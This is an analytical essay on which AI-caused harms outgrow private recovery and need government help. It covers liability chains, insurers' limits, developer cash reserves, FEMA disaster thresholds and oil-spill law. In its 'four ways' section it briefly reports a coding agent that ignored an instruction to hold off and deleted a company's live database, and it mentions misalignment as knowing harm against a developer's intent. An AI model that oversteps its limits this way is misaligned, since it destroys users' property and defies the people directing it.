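# Which AI-Caused Harms Need a Government Response

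## What it means for a harm to exceed private recovery

When an AI system harms someone, the people and companies involved usually repair the damage themselves. A shop refunds a customer, a firm restores its files from a backup, an insurer pays a claim, and sometimes a court decides who owes what. Private recovery capacity is the most that victims, insurers and liable companies can together fix or pay for without government help. The liable company may be an AI developer, which trains advanced general-purpose models, or a deployer, which uses them in its own business.

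The nearest official term is the "AI disaster". *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads to injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights or damage to property, communities or the environment. A disaster is a serious incident that may "test or exceed" a community's or society's capacity to cope "using its own resources". Those resources include the public budget, so a harm can exceed private recovery before it becomes a disaster. It can bankrupt a company and exceed what its insurers can pay while the state can still cover it without much trouble.

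### Who pays, and in what order

Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, wipes a dental practice's patient records. The owner pays first, out of savings, because wages fall due before anyone has worked out what happened. If the practice has a cyber policy, its insurer pays next, minus a deductible and up to a limit. The practice's insurer then usually takes over the right to sue whoever is legally liable, perhaps the software vendor, and that company and its insurer pay next. A few trades also have an industry pool, to which all the companies running the same kind of risk contribute so that none of them bears its worst accident alone, and the state pays only after these private sources.

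Nuclear power has the most detailed rules for who pays as losses grow. Under the Paris Convention, a treaty on liability for reactor accidents, private insurance covers at least €700 million, national cover adds at least €500 million and the member states jointly add at least €300 million, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026). Most industries have nothing so explicit, and whether the state pays at all is a political decision made after the harm occurs.

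The ladder shows who pays first, but someone else may finally bear the loss. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy* that when the law addresses harm only after it happens, victims bear the loss and must then seek compensation through procedures that can be slow, expensive and uncertain. If a claim stalls partway up the ladder, the loss stays with whoever was bearing it at that point.

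### Money, means and authority

Private recovery from a harm takes money, means and authority. Means are the people, skills, equipment and access needed to stop the harm and restore what it damaged. Authority is the legal power to order others to act, for example by closing a market or rationing electricity. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's *Definition* of coping capacity covers skills and resources, but not this legal power. The government can supply whichever of the three is missing by paying, doing the work itself, or giving binding orders.

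A lead plant near Los Angeles shows how a shortage of money alone can defeat private recovery. Exide Technologies was the last company to run a battery recycling plant in Vernon, and state officials blame the plant's dust for contaminating half a dozen communities. In October 2020 a bankruptcy judge let Exide abandon the site. The company had set aside $26.4 million, while state officials estimated that making the plant alone safe would cost $72 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court allows Exide to abandon a toxic site in Vernon* (2020). Cleaning the surrounding homes costs far more. Berg (2026), in *Exide Project Milestones and Achievements*, reported for the state's toxic substances agency that by March 2026 crews had cleaned 6,118 residential properties under an authorised budget of $643.5 million. Berg expected about 3,100 properties to remain above the agency's lower lead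 threshold after the end of the year.

California easily found private contractors to do much of the digging, and the state's contribution was mostly to pay them. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor quoted by the Los Angeles Times, blamed the shortage of money on California's rule that secured creditors collect before environmental claims do. New York, New Jersey and Michigan put the cleanup first. The money available for a harm therefore depends partly on which creditors are paid before the victims.

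An Ebola case shows the other two parts failing even though money was no obstacle. In September 2014 Thomas Eric Duncan fell ill in Dallas, and a large private hospital admitted him. Its staff could draw his blood, but confirming Ebola required public laboratories, the state's in Austin and that of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta. Texas officials also ordered the four people who had shared an apartment with him to stay at home until October 19, the end of the incubation period. No hospital or insurer could have issued such a binding order at any price. The market did have the skills and equipment to clean the apartment, and a private hazardous-waste firm did so afterwards.

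American law on contaminated land combines all three kinds of state response. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can order the companies connected with a site to clean it, clean it and bill them, or use public money to cover the costs left by companies that nobody can find or that cannot pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Environmental Remediation Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (2025) calls these costs "orphan shares". EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025* reports about $52.5 billion in commitments from responsible and third parties since 1980. That is a total of promises, with no overall cleanup cost to compare it with, but it shows that a government can take charge of a cleanup without paying for all of it.

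### Stopping, repairing and preventing

"Response" on its own means stopping a harm that is under way, and recovery means repairing the damage. Prevention comes before both. A disaster glossary from CADRI (2021), a UN disaster reduction initiative, describes recovery as restoring or improving the conditions that existed before. "State response" is broader than "response" and covers government action in both the response and recovery stages.

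At Vernon, enclosing the half-demolished plant in plastic to keep lead dust inside was response, and digging up gardens was recovery. Prevention would have meant enforcing the pollution limits that the plant repeatedly broke while regulators let it operate on a temporary permit for more than three decades. In Dallas, the blood test and the stay-at-home order were response, and cleaning the apartment was mostly recovery.

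Stopping a harm tends to take means and authority, often within hours, while repairing it tends to take money, which can come later. Private parties may therefore be unable to stop a harm while it is spreading but able to repair the damage afterward. Speed matters for prevention too. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that for fast harms, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, remedies after the event may come too late to matter. They also note that liability can both repair and prevent harm, because a court's award compensates one victim and the threat of further awards makes companies more careful.

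### Four ways AI causes harm

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) groups the ways severe harm can arise largely by who, if anyone, intended it. A simpler version of its list is useful for working out who is likely to pay.

Since April 2025 the FBI has recorded campaigns in which attackers use AI-generated voices to pose as senior US officials and get at accounts, information or money, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Victims seldom find the criminals, who are often judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay the damages in full. Unless the law also holds a platform or developer liable, the victims and their insurers bear the loss.

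AI also fails in ordinary use, without any ill intent. Shah and colleagues describe an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. The grid company that deployed the agent is the obvious first defendant.

AI systems sometimes act beyond their instructions. In July 2025 a user told a coding agent to hold off on changes, but it deleted the live database of the user's company. The World Internet Conference also records this incident. Shah and colleagues use a narrower category, misalignment, for systems that knowingly cause harm against the developer's intent. That distinction matters more to engineers than to the company, which has lost its database either way. The company still faces the awkward question of whether the user who gave the agent access, the platform that ran it or the developer that trained the model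 should pay.

Finally, harm can come from many systems reacting the same way. If dozens of trading programs built on the same model all sell on the same signal, the price can collapse even though each program did roughly what its owner wanted. This is one form of what the DeepMind paper calls structural risk, harm that changing one person's behaviour or one system's controls would not have prevented. There may be no liable company. Insurers also face a correlated loss, in which so many customers claim at once that the other customers' premiums cannot cover the claims.

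Other lists divide AI harms differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups unreliable systems and loss of control under malfunctions, and its systemic risks are slower ones, to jobs and human autonomy. Real events will also mix the four categories. Someone who tricks a badly secured agent into emptying a bank account has misused one system and exposed the failure of another, and the victim may have a claim against more than one party.

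### Proof, and the number of companies

A victim normally has to show that a particular party caused the loss. With AI that can be hard even when the loss is plain, because nobody may be able to reconstruct why a model produced a given output, and several companies may have shaped it. Tran describes a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical advice chatbot on an openly available American model. If the advice is wrong, the local firm is a fairly clear defendant, but the American developer's responsibility is legally unsettled. If the local firm is also too small to pay, private recovery fails even though the developer has enough money, because the patient's claim against the developer is doubtful.

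Lawmakers and courts have found ways around this in other fields. American courts read the contaminated-land statute as imposing joint and several liability, under which any one contributor can owe the entire bill and must then try to recover the others' shares from them. The nuclear treaties direct every claim to the reactor operator, who is liable regardless of fault. Tran doubts that the nuclear approach would transfer easily to AI, because a reactor operator is a large company with deep reserves, while the AI firm closest to the victim may be a start-up.

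Insurance is a partial solution, because a policy can compensate victims without anyone settling which firm in the chain was to blame. Some insurers are piloting cover for losses from chatbot errors. Tran, following the political scientist Louis Pauly, expects private cover to work best where victims are identifiable and harm is easy to measure. Where harm is complex and unfolds fast, as in a financial crash, governments have historically had to step in.

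### A refund from Air Canada

One small case has every feature that makes private recovery easy. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that a traveller could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Moffatt bought two flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy excluded requests made after travel. The chatbot's reply had included a link to the page that set out this policy.

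In Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, a chatbot included. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, he found, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, a total of C$812.02, within 14 days. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to C$10 more than the total Rivers worked from, so Moffatt came out slightly short.)

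Moffatt was the only victim and had a screenshot. There was only one defendant, and no one raised the question of which company had built the chatbot. The loss was a price difference that was easy to calculate, and a payment fully reversed it. Even so, Moffatt bore the loss for 15 months before the ruling.

A public tribunal decided the case, and a provincial court could have enforced the order, but that is not a state response in the sense used for disasters. Courts are always open to every claimant, and private recovery depends on them much as it depends on banks. A state response begins when the parties cannot deal with the harm even with the courts' help, so the government has to pay, do the work or give orders.

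For larger harms, the test is whether private money, means or authority runs out first, and at what size. Each is measured differently. Exide ran out of money at roughly $100 million, counting the $75 million or more it had spent on closing the plant since 2017 and the sum it had set aside. Means are measured in crews, machines and hours. Authority runs out when someone who has to comply refuses, which can happen with four people in one apartment. A multibillion-dollar loss spread over well-insured firms may need no government response, while a single infection can need a public laboratory and a legal order on the same day.

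Knowing which part of private recovery fails first also helps a government choose its response. If there are too few repair crews, compensation will not restore electricity any sooner. Officials have little reason to take over the repairs if the only shortage is money.

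## How much loss AI companies and insurers can absorb

Money is the easiest part of private recovery to measure, because anyone can compare a possible loss with the cash holdings that large companies publish and the limits that insurers write into their policies. A company's assets also affect how careful it is, because a firm that couldn't pay for a disaster has less to gain from preventing one.

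### Why a firm can ignore a loss it cannot pay

A firm with assets of 10 and a one-in-ten chance of causing a loss of 100 creates a total expected loss of 10. The firm can lose only what it owns, so the disaster would cost it 10, and its own expected loss is only 1.

Suppose the firm could buy a safeguard that costs 4 and removes the danger completely. Society as a whole would benefit, because the safeguard prevents an average loss of 10. But the firm would keep 6 with the safeguard and an average of 9 without it, since it would keep 10 nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time. It would therefore turn down this safeguard and any other that cost more than 1. A firm with assets of 200 and the same danger would buy the safeguard, because it would keep 196 with it and an average of 190 without it. Both firms are liable for the same damages, but liability gives the full incentive to prevent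 harm only to the firm that could pay them.

This is the judgment-proof problem. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists it first among the distortions that weaken liability. Another is "charity hazard", in which a firm takes less care because it expects a government bailout. Trout expects market pressure to do more to prevent faulty products than disasters that harm people who aren't customers.

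Insurance can restore some of the lost caution. Suppose the firm must hold cover of 40, and the insurer charges a premium equal to the average claim, which is 4 without the safeguard and zero with it. The firm keeps 6 if it installs the safeguard and an average of 5.4 after the premium if it does not, so it installs the safeguard. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is installed. Otherwise, the insurer has to charge careful and careless firms the same premium, and the firm skips the safeguard again.

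The firm also would not choose to buy the policy, because it keeps 9 on average when it is uninsured and careless, and the cover would mostly protect other people. Trout therefore doubts that developers will set up a specialist insurer for AI catastrophes unless lawmakers require them to hold the cover. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in that conclusion, but this does not affect the arithmetic.

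### What the largest developers hold

OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of insurance cover, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Anthropic settled a copyright lawsuit for $1.5 billion, five times that amount. CSIS describes the money as coming from Anthropic's balance sheet. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully pay for the settlement, so insurers may have paid part. Either way, Anthropic paid much of the settlement itself, in a case where the total was negotiated and there was no emergency.

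Anthropic told investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents, according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). The warning appears in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), dated October 26, the registration document that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports a further warning that, after a catastrophe, a single insurer or even the whole industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm. Lawyers include such warnings partly to head off shareholder lawsuits, so a risk need not be likely to be mentioned. But Anthropic's warnings carry some weight because the company buys insurance and knows what is available.

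Anthropic's own cash is a much larger resource. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the filing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Its cash flow for the first half of 2026 was $3.9 billion. It reported a net loss of about $80 billion for those six months, but the loss came from revaluing notes as its shares gained value, which used no cash. According to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with larger cash reserves at the end of June.

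Anthropic's share sale in November then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Part of that went to existing shareholders who were also selling, not to the company, so the full amount cannot be added to the $131 billion.

Victims would have to compete with others for this cash. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic has promised roughly $800 billion for computing power, and Williams thinks the company could struggle to keep such promises if its revenue grows slowly. Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's legal losses, however large. But CSIS finds that AI vendors tend to cap their liability, which pushes the remaining risk onto the businesses that deploy the models and from them onto consumers.

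Anthropic is also an unusually rich defendant. The small firm behind the medical chatbot in Tran's example is much more like the firm with assets of 10.

### Why insurers hold back

Insurers' standard test for new risks is a set of nine conditions called the Berliner criteria, after the insurance scholar Baruch Berliner. Losses should occur at random, and an insurer should be able to estimate the largest possible loss, the average loss and how often losses happen. It should know roughly as much about the risk as its customer does. The premium has to be acceptable to both, and the policy limit has to be high enough for the cover to be worth buying. The cover must also be consistent with public policy and the law.

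The Geneva Association, a research body that insurers fund, applied the test to generative AI in 2025. By CSIS's account, the technology failed outright on the largest possible loss, on loss frequency and on information. (CSIS puts five more criteria under strain in its summary and six in its list of findings.)

An insurer has to hold enough capital to survive the largest possible loss. The loss from a warehouse fire is limited to the value of the building and its contents. But a general-purpose model may be writing software for a hospital and moving money for a bank at the same time, so nobody can set a credible upper limit on the losses it could cause.

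Insurers struggle to estimate how often AI systems will cause losses because the systems keep changing. A motor insurer can learn a lot from last year's crashes. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks AI agents can finish unaided is doubling roughly every four months, so a claim from two years ago involves a system that has little in common with today's. The worst incidents are also becoming more severe, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death cases by 2025, according to the same report.

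CSIS considers the information problem the most basic of the three. An insurer usually cannot see which models a customer runs, what it uses them for, or whether its stated safety controls exist. As a result, the riskiest customers have the most reason to buy insurance, and customers have less reason to be careful once they are covered.

Liability law may make the information even scarcer. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the new risks of their own models. An insurer would want those findings before setting a price.

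Most AI risk falls under ordinary business policies that insurers wrote without AI in mind. Insurers call this "silent" cover, since the policies neither mention nor exclude AI, and generally accept for now that it applies. The dental practice whose agent wiped its records could probably still claim, but it may lose that cover at its next renewal. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and by April state regulators had approved over 80 percent of the requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to, and CSIS does not yet know how many will.

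A few specialists sell insurance that explicitly covers AI. The insurer CFC added this cover to seven product lines in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Limits on such policies reach only $25–50 million per customer.

Correlated loss is the hardest part to fix with better data. An insurer might have 1,000 business customers, each with $10 million of cover and a 1 percent chance of a full claim in any year. If their losses are unrelated, about ten of them claim in a typical year, and the insurer pays out $100 million against, say, $150 million in premiums. It would very rarely see 20 claims. But if 300 of those customers use the same developer's model and one defect causes a full claim from each, the insurer owes $3 billion, which is 20 years of premiums. Its claim rate might still look normal when averaged over a century,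 but it would owe the $3 billion all at once.

Three model providers supply over 80 percent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so many of an insurer's customers could realistically depend on the same provider. Insurers normally handle a large risk by passing part of it to reinsurers, which insure the insurers and spread losses across regions and industries. This doesn't work if the same AI failure hits a hospital chain in Ohio and a retailer in Spain on the same morning.

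### Four sizes of loss

The table compares four losses with the resources of a hypothetical large developer that has the $300 million of insurance cover reported for OpenAI and the $131 billion of cash that Mowshowitz reports for Anthropic. The last column uses the combined capital of American property and casualty insurers, which cover buildings, vehicles and business liability. That capital was about $1.1 trillion at the end of 2024.

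| Loss | Share paid by $300 million of cover | What remains, as a share of $131 billion in cash | Whole loss as a share of US insurers' capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 30% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| $20 billion | 1.5% | 15% | 2% |
| $100 billion | 0.3% | 76% | 9% |
| $1 trillion | 0.03% | more than seven times the cash | 91% |

A $1 billion loss uses up a large developer's insurance but little of its cash, and hurts its results for a quarter. If a start-up with a $50 million specialist policy causes the same loss, its insurer pays a twentieth of it and the start-up fails, unless the victims can also recover money from the developer that supplies its AI.

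At $20 billion, the insurance covers very little of the loss and the developer pays almost all of it, which it can afford to do. At Anthropic's first-half rate of cash flow, rebuilding the reserve would take about two and a half years. The 2 percent in the last column understates the strain on insurers, because the $1.1 trillion is spread across many separate companies, each liable only for the policies it wrote, and the same capital backs every insured house and car in the country. If a handful of cyber insurers held most of the $20 billion, some of them could fail even though the loss was small for the industry as a whole.

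A loss of $100 billion would take three-quarters of the developer's cash when its computing suppliers also want to be paid. The developer would have to seriously consider bankruptcy, and how much victims recovered would then depend largely on which creditors the law pays first, as it did at Exide. The direct loss would probably also cause wider economic damage. Trout and colleagues describe a worst case in which about $100 billion of direct damage sets off a slowdown that erases several trillion dollars of GDP, partly because insurers suddenly withdraw cover. They note that in the months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the loss of terrorism insurance froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. Victims could not recover most of such wider losses from anyone.

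If a loss reached $1 trillion, all of the developer's cash would cover 13 percent of it. Covering the rest would take nearly four-fifths of American insurers' capital, leaving little to back ordinary policies, and no insurer has agreed to pay that much. Victims or the public would bear the remaining loss.

Private money from one rich, clearly liable developer therefore seems to run out between $20 billion and a little over $100 billion. These figures assume that the victims can prove who is to blame. If they cannot, the developer's money is unavailable, and the victims bear even the $1 billion loss themselves, apart from whatever their own insurers have not excluded.

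### Could insurance catch up?

Insurers once excluded cyber losses too, but a market for cyber coverage developed anyway. Narrow exclusions appeared in the late 1990s, separate cyber policies became their own line of business in the 2010s, and CSIS finds that early specialist AI insurers are closely following the same path. Trout and colleagues think AI policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers pool their incident data and build common standards and catastrophe models. The report's lead author works at an AI insurer and several co-authors work for established insurers, so they have both expertise in the market and a commercial interest in its growth.

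Their forecast may well be right, and if so, the first row of the table would change considerably. A $5 billion policy would pay all of a $1 billion loss and a quarter of a $20 billion loss, but only 5 percent of a $100 billion loss.

It might not pay even that much for the kind of event that could reach $100 billion. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude "currently uninsurable accumulation risks", such as the failure of an upstream model provider. Their plan for growing the market therefore leaves out this kind of correlated loss, at least at first. For the most extreme harms, they look to other arrangements, such as a mutual insurer owned by developers, catastrophe bonds and government backstops.

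Cyber insurance is also a slightly discouraging model. It took about 20 years to mature, which would be a long time for AI, whose abilities change several times between annual policy renewals. According to CSIS, cyber insurers never developed a reliable way to verify customers' security in that time. Insurers and policyholders also went to court over whether ordinary policies covered NotPetya, a destructive malware attack in 2017.

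### Could a developer sell shares to pay?

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). At that price, it could raise another $100 billion by selling new investors about 6 percent of the company. It therefore seems odd to call such a developer judgment-proof.

This is a good objection as far as the incentive to be careful is concerned. Shareholders with $1.5 trillion at stake have a strong reason to avoid a disaster that could wipe it out, since they would lose far more than the company's cash. A developer like this has far more to lose from a $100 billion accident than the firm with assets of 10.

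Compensating victims is harder, because the company would have to sell the shares after the catastrophe. New investors' money would go to claimants, and the most the investors could get in return is the entire company. They would therefore invest only if the company, once free of the claims, were worth more than the claims. A company valued at $1.5 trillion before the catastrophe could lose up to 93 percent of its value and still meet that condition for a $100 billion liability. For a $1 trillion liability, it could lose no more than a third.

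A developer that had just caused a trillion-dollar disaster would probably lose much more than a third. Customers would leave, and governments might order its models offline. It would still be bound by computing commitments it had made in expectation of revenue that the disaster destroyed. Rivals might be too weakened to buy it. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI could hurt its business, even if its own models did not cause the harm.

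Valuations this large also change quickly. Anthropic's shares opened 34 percent above the issue price on their first day, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). That added about half a trillion dollars in value with no change in what the company owned, and the gain could be lost just as fast after a catastrophe.

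A company might in theory be able to cover $100 billion in claims by selling shares. But buyers would have to commit before anyone knew the final total, and investors who suspect it will exceed $100 billion will wait.

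## Disaster declarations and the responsible party

Even a company that could eventually raise enough money may not do so quickly, so governments need a rule for when to step in. American law has two different ones. Under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, the President can send federal money and staff when a disaster is too much for a state to handle. Under the law on oil spills, federal officials direct the cleanup and the company responsible for the spill pays for it.

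### How a governor asks for help

In the United States, local officials respond to a disaster first, with help from charities and neighbouring towns, and the state steps in if they cannot cope. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Primer on Responding to and Recovering from Major Disasters and Emergencies* (2023) explains that federal help then comes only if the President approves it, almost always at the governor's request.

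Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *The Declaration Process*, a governor normally has 30 days after the event to request a major disaster declaration. The governor must find that the state and its local governments cannot respond effectively on their own and need federal help on top of their own resources, charity and insurance payments. The governor must also activate the state's emergency plan and certify that the state will pay its share. State officials and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) usually survey the damage together, and FEMA makes a recommendation to the President. The President alone decides, and a governor can appeal a refusal once.

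Because the test is what the state can handle, a company's inability to pay, as at Exide, is not enough to qualify.

When a governor asks for money for public bodies, FEMA considers the estimated cost, heavy damage in particular places, insurance, earlier efforts to limit damage, other disasters in the past 12 months and help available from other federal programmes. It subtracts insurance that the law required the state or its local governments to hold, even if they did not buy it. This limits moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss.

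### The per-person figure

Cost usually matters most in deciding whether to declare a disaster. Public assistance pays for emergency work and for repairs to the property of governments and some nonprofit organisations. FEMA divides the estimated cost of this assistance by the state's population and compares the result with a fixed amount per resident. That amount rose from $1.94 to $2.01 on October 1, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *FEMA Tweaks Disaster Aid Math*, a summary of federal notices.

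Delaware had 989,948 residents at the 2020 census, so its threshold is just under $2 million. California had about 39.5 million, so its threshold is about $79.5 million. The regulations also set a minimum of $1 million per disaster, but inflation has raised the per-person amount enough that even the threshold for Wyoming, the least populous state, is now above that minimum.

*Understanding State Capacity for Emergency Management* (Stienstra, Horn and colleagues, 2026) examines a storm that hit Delaware in February 2026. The eligible public costs came to $4,037,306, or $4.08 per resident, more than twice the statewide indicator of $1.94 then in force. The county indicator was $4.86 per resident, and costs reached $6.54 in Kent County and $10.58 in Sussex County, but only $0.50 in New Castle County. The governor requested a declaration in March. President Trump declared a major disaster on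 May 29 and made public assistance available only in Kent and Sussex.

The same storm in California would have cost about 10 cents per resident. In 2013, tornadoes devastated several rural communities in Illinois, but the damage fell short of the threshold for such a populous state. FEMA can recommend aid based on concentrated local damage, but it doesn't have to. Defenders of the formula usually argue that a big state has a big tax base and should look after its own small towns.

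If the President approves a disaster declaration, the federal government normally pays 75 percent of eligible costs. FEMA recommends up to 90 percent when federal spending on the disaster reaches a threshold, which FEMA's *Notice of Adjustment of Statewide Per Capita Indicator* (2026) sets at $189 per resident for 2026. That is about $187 million for Delaware and $7.5 billion for California. FEMA can also recommend that the federal government pay for all emergency work in the first days, whatever the cost per resident.

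None of these figures binds the President. FEMA proposed in 2020 to raise the main threshold, which it has used since 1986, but the regulations in force in August 2026 still contained the old formula. The threshold now predicts the President's decisions less reliably. Studies of earlier years by FEMA and by Congress's auditors found that 80 percent and 99 percent of declared disasters, respectively, had exceeded it. Stienstra and colleagues find that since January 2025, states whose costs exceed it have not consistently received a declaration.

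States may soon have to manage more on their own. A council that President Trump set up to review FEMA issued its recommendations in May 2026, and Congress is considering separate bills. The proposals differ, but Stienstra and colleagues note that both the council's recommendations and the bills would give states a larger role. FEMA is already short of people. It began the 2025 hurricane season with 12 percent of its incident management staff available, according to an audit described in the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026). If an AI disaster happened in a busy August, FEMA would therefore need the same staff for it and for hurricanes.

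### What public damage leaves out

Suppose an AI-run cyberattack stops card payments and deliveries across Delaware for a week. Businesses lose $500 million in sales, and state and local agencies spend $1 million on emergency work. The lost sales do not count towards the threshold, because FEMA does not aid private businesses. The public cost is about $1.01 per resident, half the threshold. The winter storm, with $4 million of public costs, passed the threshold.

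Deaths do not count towards FEMA's damage threshold for disaster declarations. In June 2016 a gunman killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, and almost all of the physical damage was to the club itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Stafford Act Assistance and Acts of Terrorism* (2023) applies the Department of Transportation's value of $9.1 million per life saved, which puts the loss of life at roughly $446 million. That is more than sixteen times Florida's threshold, which was about $27 million at the report's rate of $1.42 per person.

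Florida's governor asked for an emergency declaration and $5 million, not a major disaster declaration. President Obama refused, partly because the governor had not shown that the response was beyond the state's capacity. That was a defensible reading of the law, because the state could pay its police and federal money could not reverse the deaths.

FEMA uses a separate test for aid to households. It estimates the cost of helping people with housing and other urgent needs, then divides that by the state's total taxable resources in millions of dollars. After floods in Wisconsin in August 2025, the estimate was $33.1 million and the state's taxable resources were $461,100 million, which gives a ratio of 71.9. Between 2008 and 2016, 85 percent of requests with a ratio above 25 succeeded. This test does count private losses, but mainly uninsured damage to homes and belongings, which doesn't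 include savings lost to an AI-run fraud. FEMA considers deaths, injuries and lost work only when the uninsured damage and the state's finances leave the need unclear.

Businesses can sometimes get federal disaster loans, which they have to repay. After Pulse, the Small Business Administration approved five, for a total of $353,400.

### Why the cause matters

The Stafford Act defines a major disaster as a natural catastrophe or, "regardless of cause, any fire, flood, or explosion", that does enough damage to warrant federal help, so cost alone does not make an event a major disaster. An emergency is any occasion on which the President decides that states need federal help to save lives, protect property or public health, or avert a catastrophe.

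The 1974 disaster relief law ended its definitions of both a major disaster and an emergency with "or other catastrophe". President Carter used the emergency power for toxic waste at Love Canal in 1978 and for the arrival of thousands of Cuban refugees in 1980. In 1988 Congress deliberately narrowed the definition of a major disaster by removing "other catastrophe". Senators explained in their report that they had not designed the law for "the occasionally catastrophic consequences of social, economic, or political activity", a phrase that fits an AI disaster well.

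A lawyer could still read the list as exhaustive, treat everything on it as an example, or read the natural part broadly and the human part narrowly. The best evidence for a broad reading of the natural part is that President Trump declared major disasters for COVID-19, although pandemics are not on the list. The refusal of a major disaster declaration for poisoned water in Flint, Michigan, is the best evidence that presidents read the human part narrowly.

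An AI-caused event with no fire, flood or explosion would therefore probably qualify only as an emergency. Oddly, this means the same mistake by an AI agent running a power grid could lead to either kind of declaration. If the agent overloads a line and starts a wildfire, the fire can be a major disaster. If the mistake only cuts off the power, an emergency declaration is likely, as in the 2003 blackout. An agent that opens a dam's gates could also cause a major disaster, but corrupting the records of every hospital in the state probably would not qualify as one.

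One advantage of emergency status is that FEMA applies no per-person figure. Help can also arrive quickly. President Clinton declared an emergency on the day of the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, and federal search teams began to arrive that afternoon. When the main responsibility is federal, the President can act without a governor's request, as happened after the attack on the Pentagon in 2001. An AI-run attack on federal networks might qualify in the same way.

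But an emergency declaration provides narrower help, and it does not pay to repair or replace public buildings and equipment. It can include aid to households, but only 18 of the 281 emergency declarations between 1990 and 2015 did, according to the Congressional Research Service. Federal spending is limited to $5 million per emergency, though the President can exceed that if the danger continues and other help would come too late. The Stafford Act isn't the only route for a digital disaster, because Congress created a separate power for significant cyber incidents in 2021.

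British law defines an emergency mainly by its consequences rather than its cause. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, an event can be an emergency if it threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes loss of life and disruption to communications, health services or supplies of money, food, water or energy. A software failure that stopped payments nationwide could qualify even if it caused no physical damage. The Act mainly provides powers rather than money. If existing laws are insufficient and the need is urgent, ministers can issue temporary regulations that, for example, restrict movement or requisition property. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most, and Parliament can cancel them sooner. Ministers have been reluctant to use this power, and relied on other laws even during COVID-19.

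### Deepwater Horizon

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef off Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Alaska asked for an emergency declaration, and President George H.W. Bush refused. The mayor of Valdez told Congress that officials saw the spill as a man-made disaster and therefore outside FEMA's role. Congress then passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which made the party responsible for a spill liable for cleanup costs and damages.

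The Act names a responsible party in advance, which for an offshore well is the company that holds the lease or permit for the area. The company must pay for the cleanup and for damage whether or not it was careless. Federal officials can direct the response from the start and bill the company later. An oil spill trust fund, financed mostly by a tax on oil, pays when the company is unknown, refuses or is slow. Victims normally claim from the company first. If it has not settled within 90 days, they can sue it or claim from the fund. The government then takes over the claims against the company that the fund has paid.

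The Act also covers lost earnings. A fisherman can claim for a ruined season even if the oil never touched his boat. American courts usually reject such claims under ordinary negligence law, which generally requires injury to the claimant or the claimant's property.

On April 20, 2010, the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. More than 200 million gallons of oil escaped before engineers capped the well in July. The government declared its first "Spill of National Significance" and put Admiral Thad Allen of the Coast Guard in charge of the response. FEMA mostly helped with communications, even though an explosion had caused the spill.

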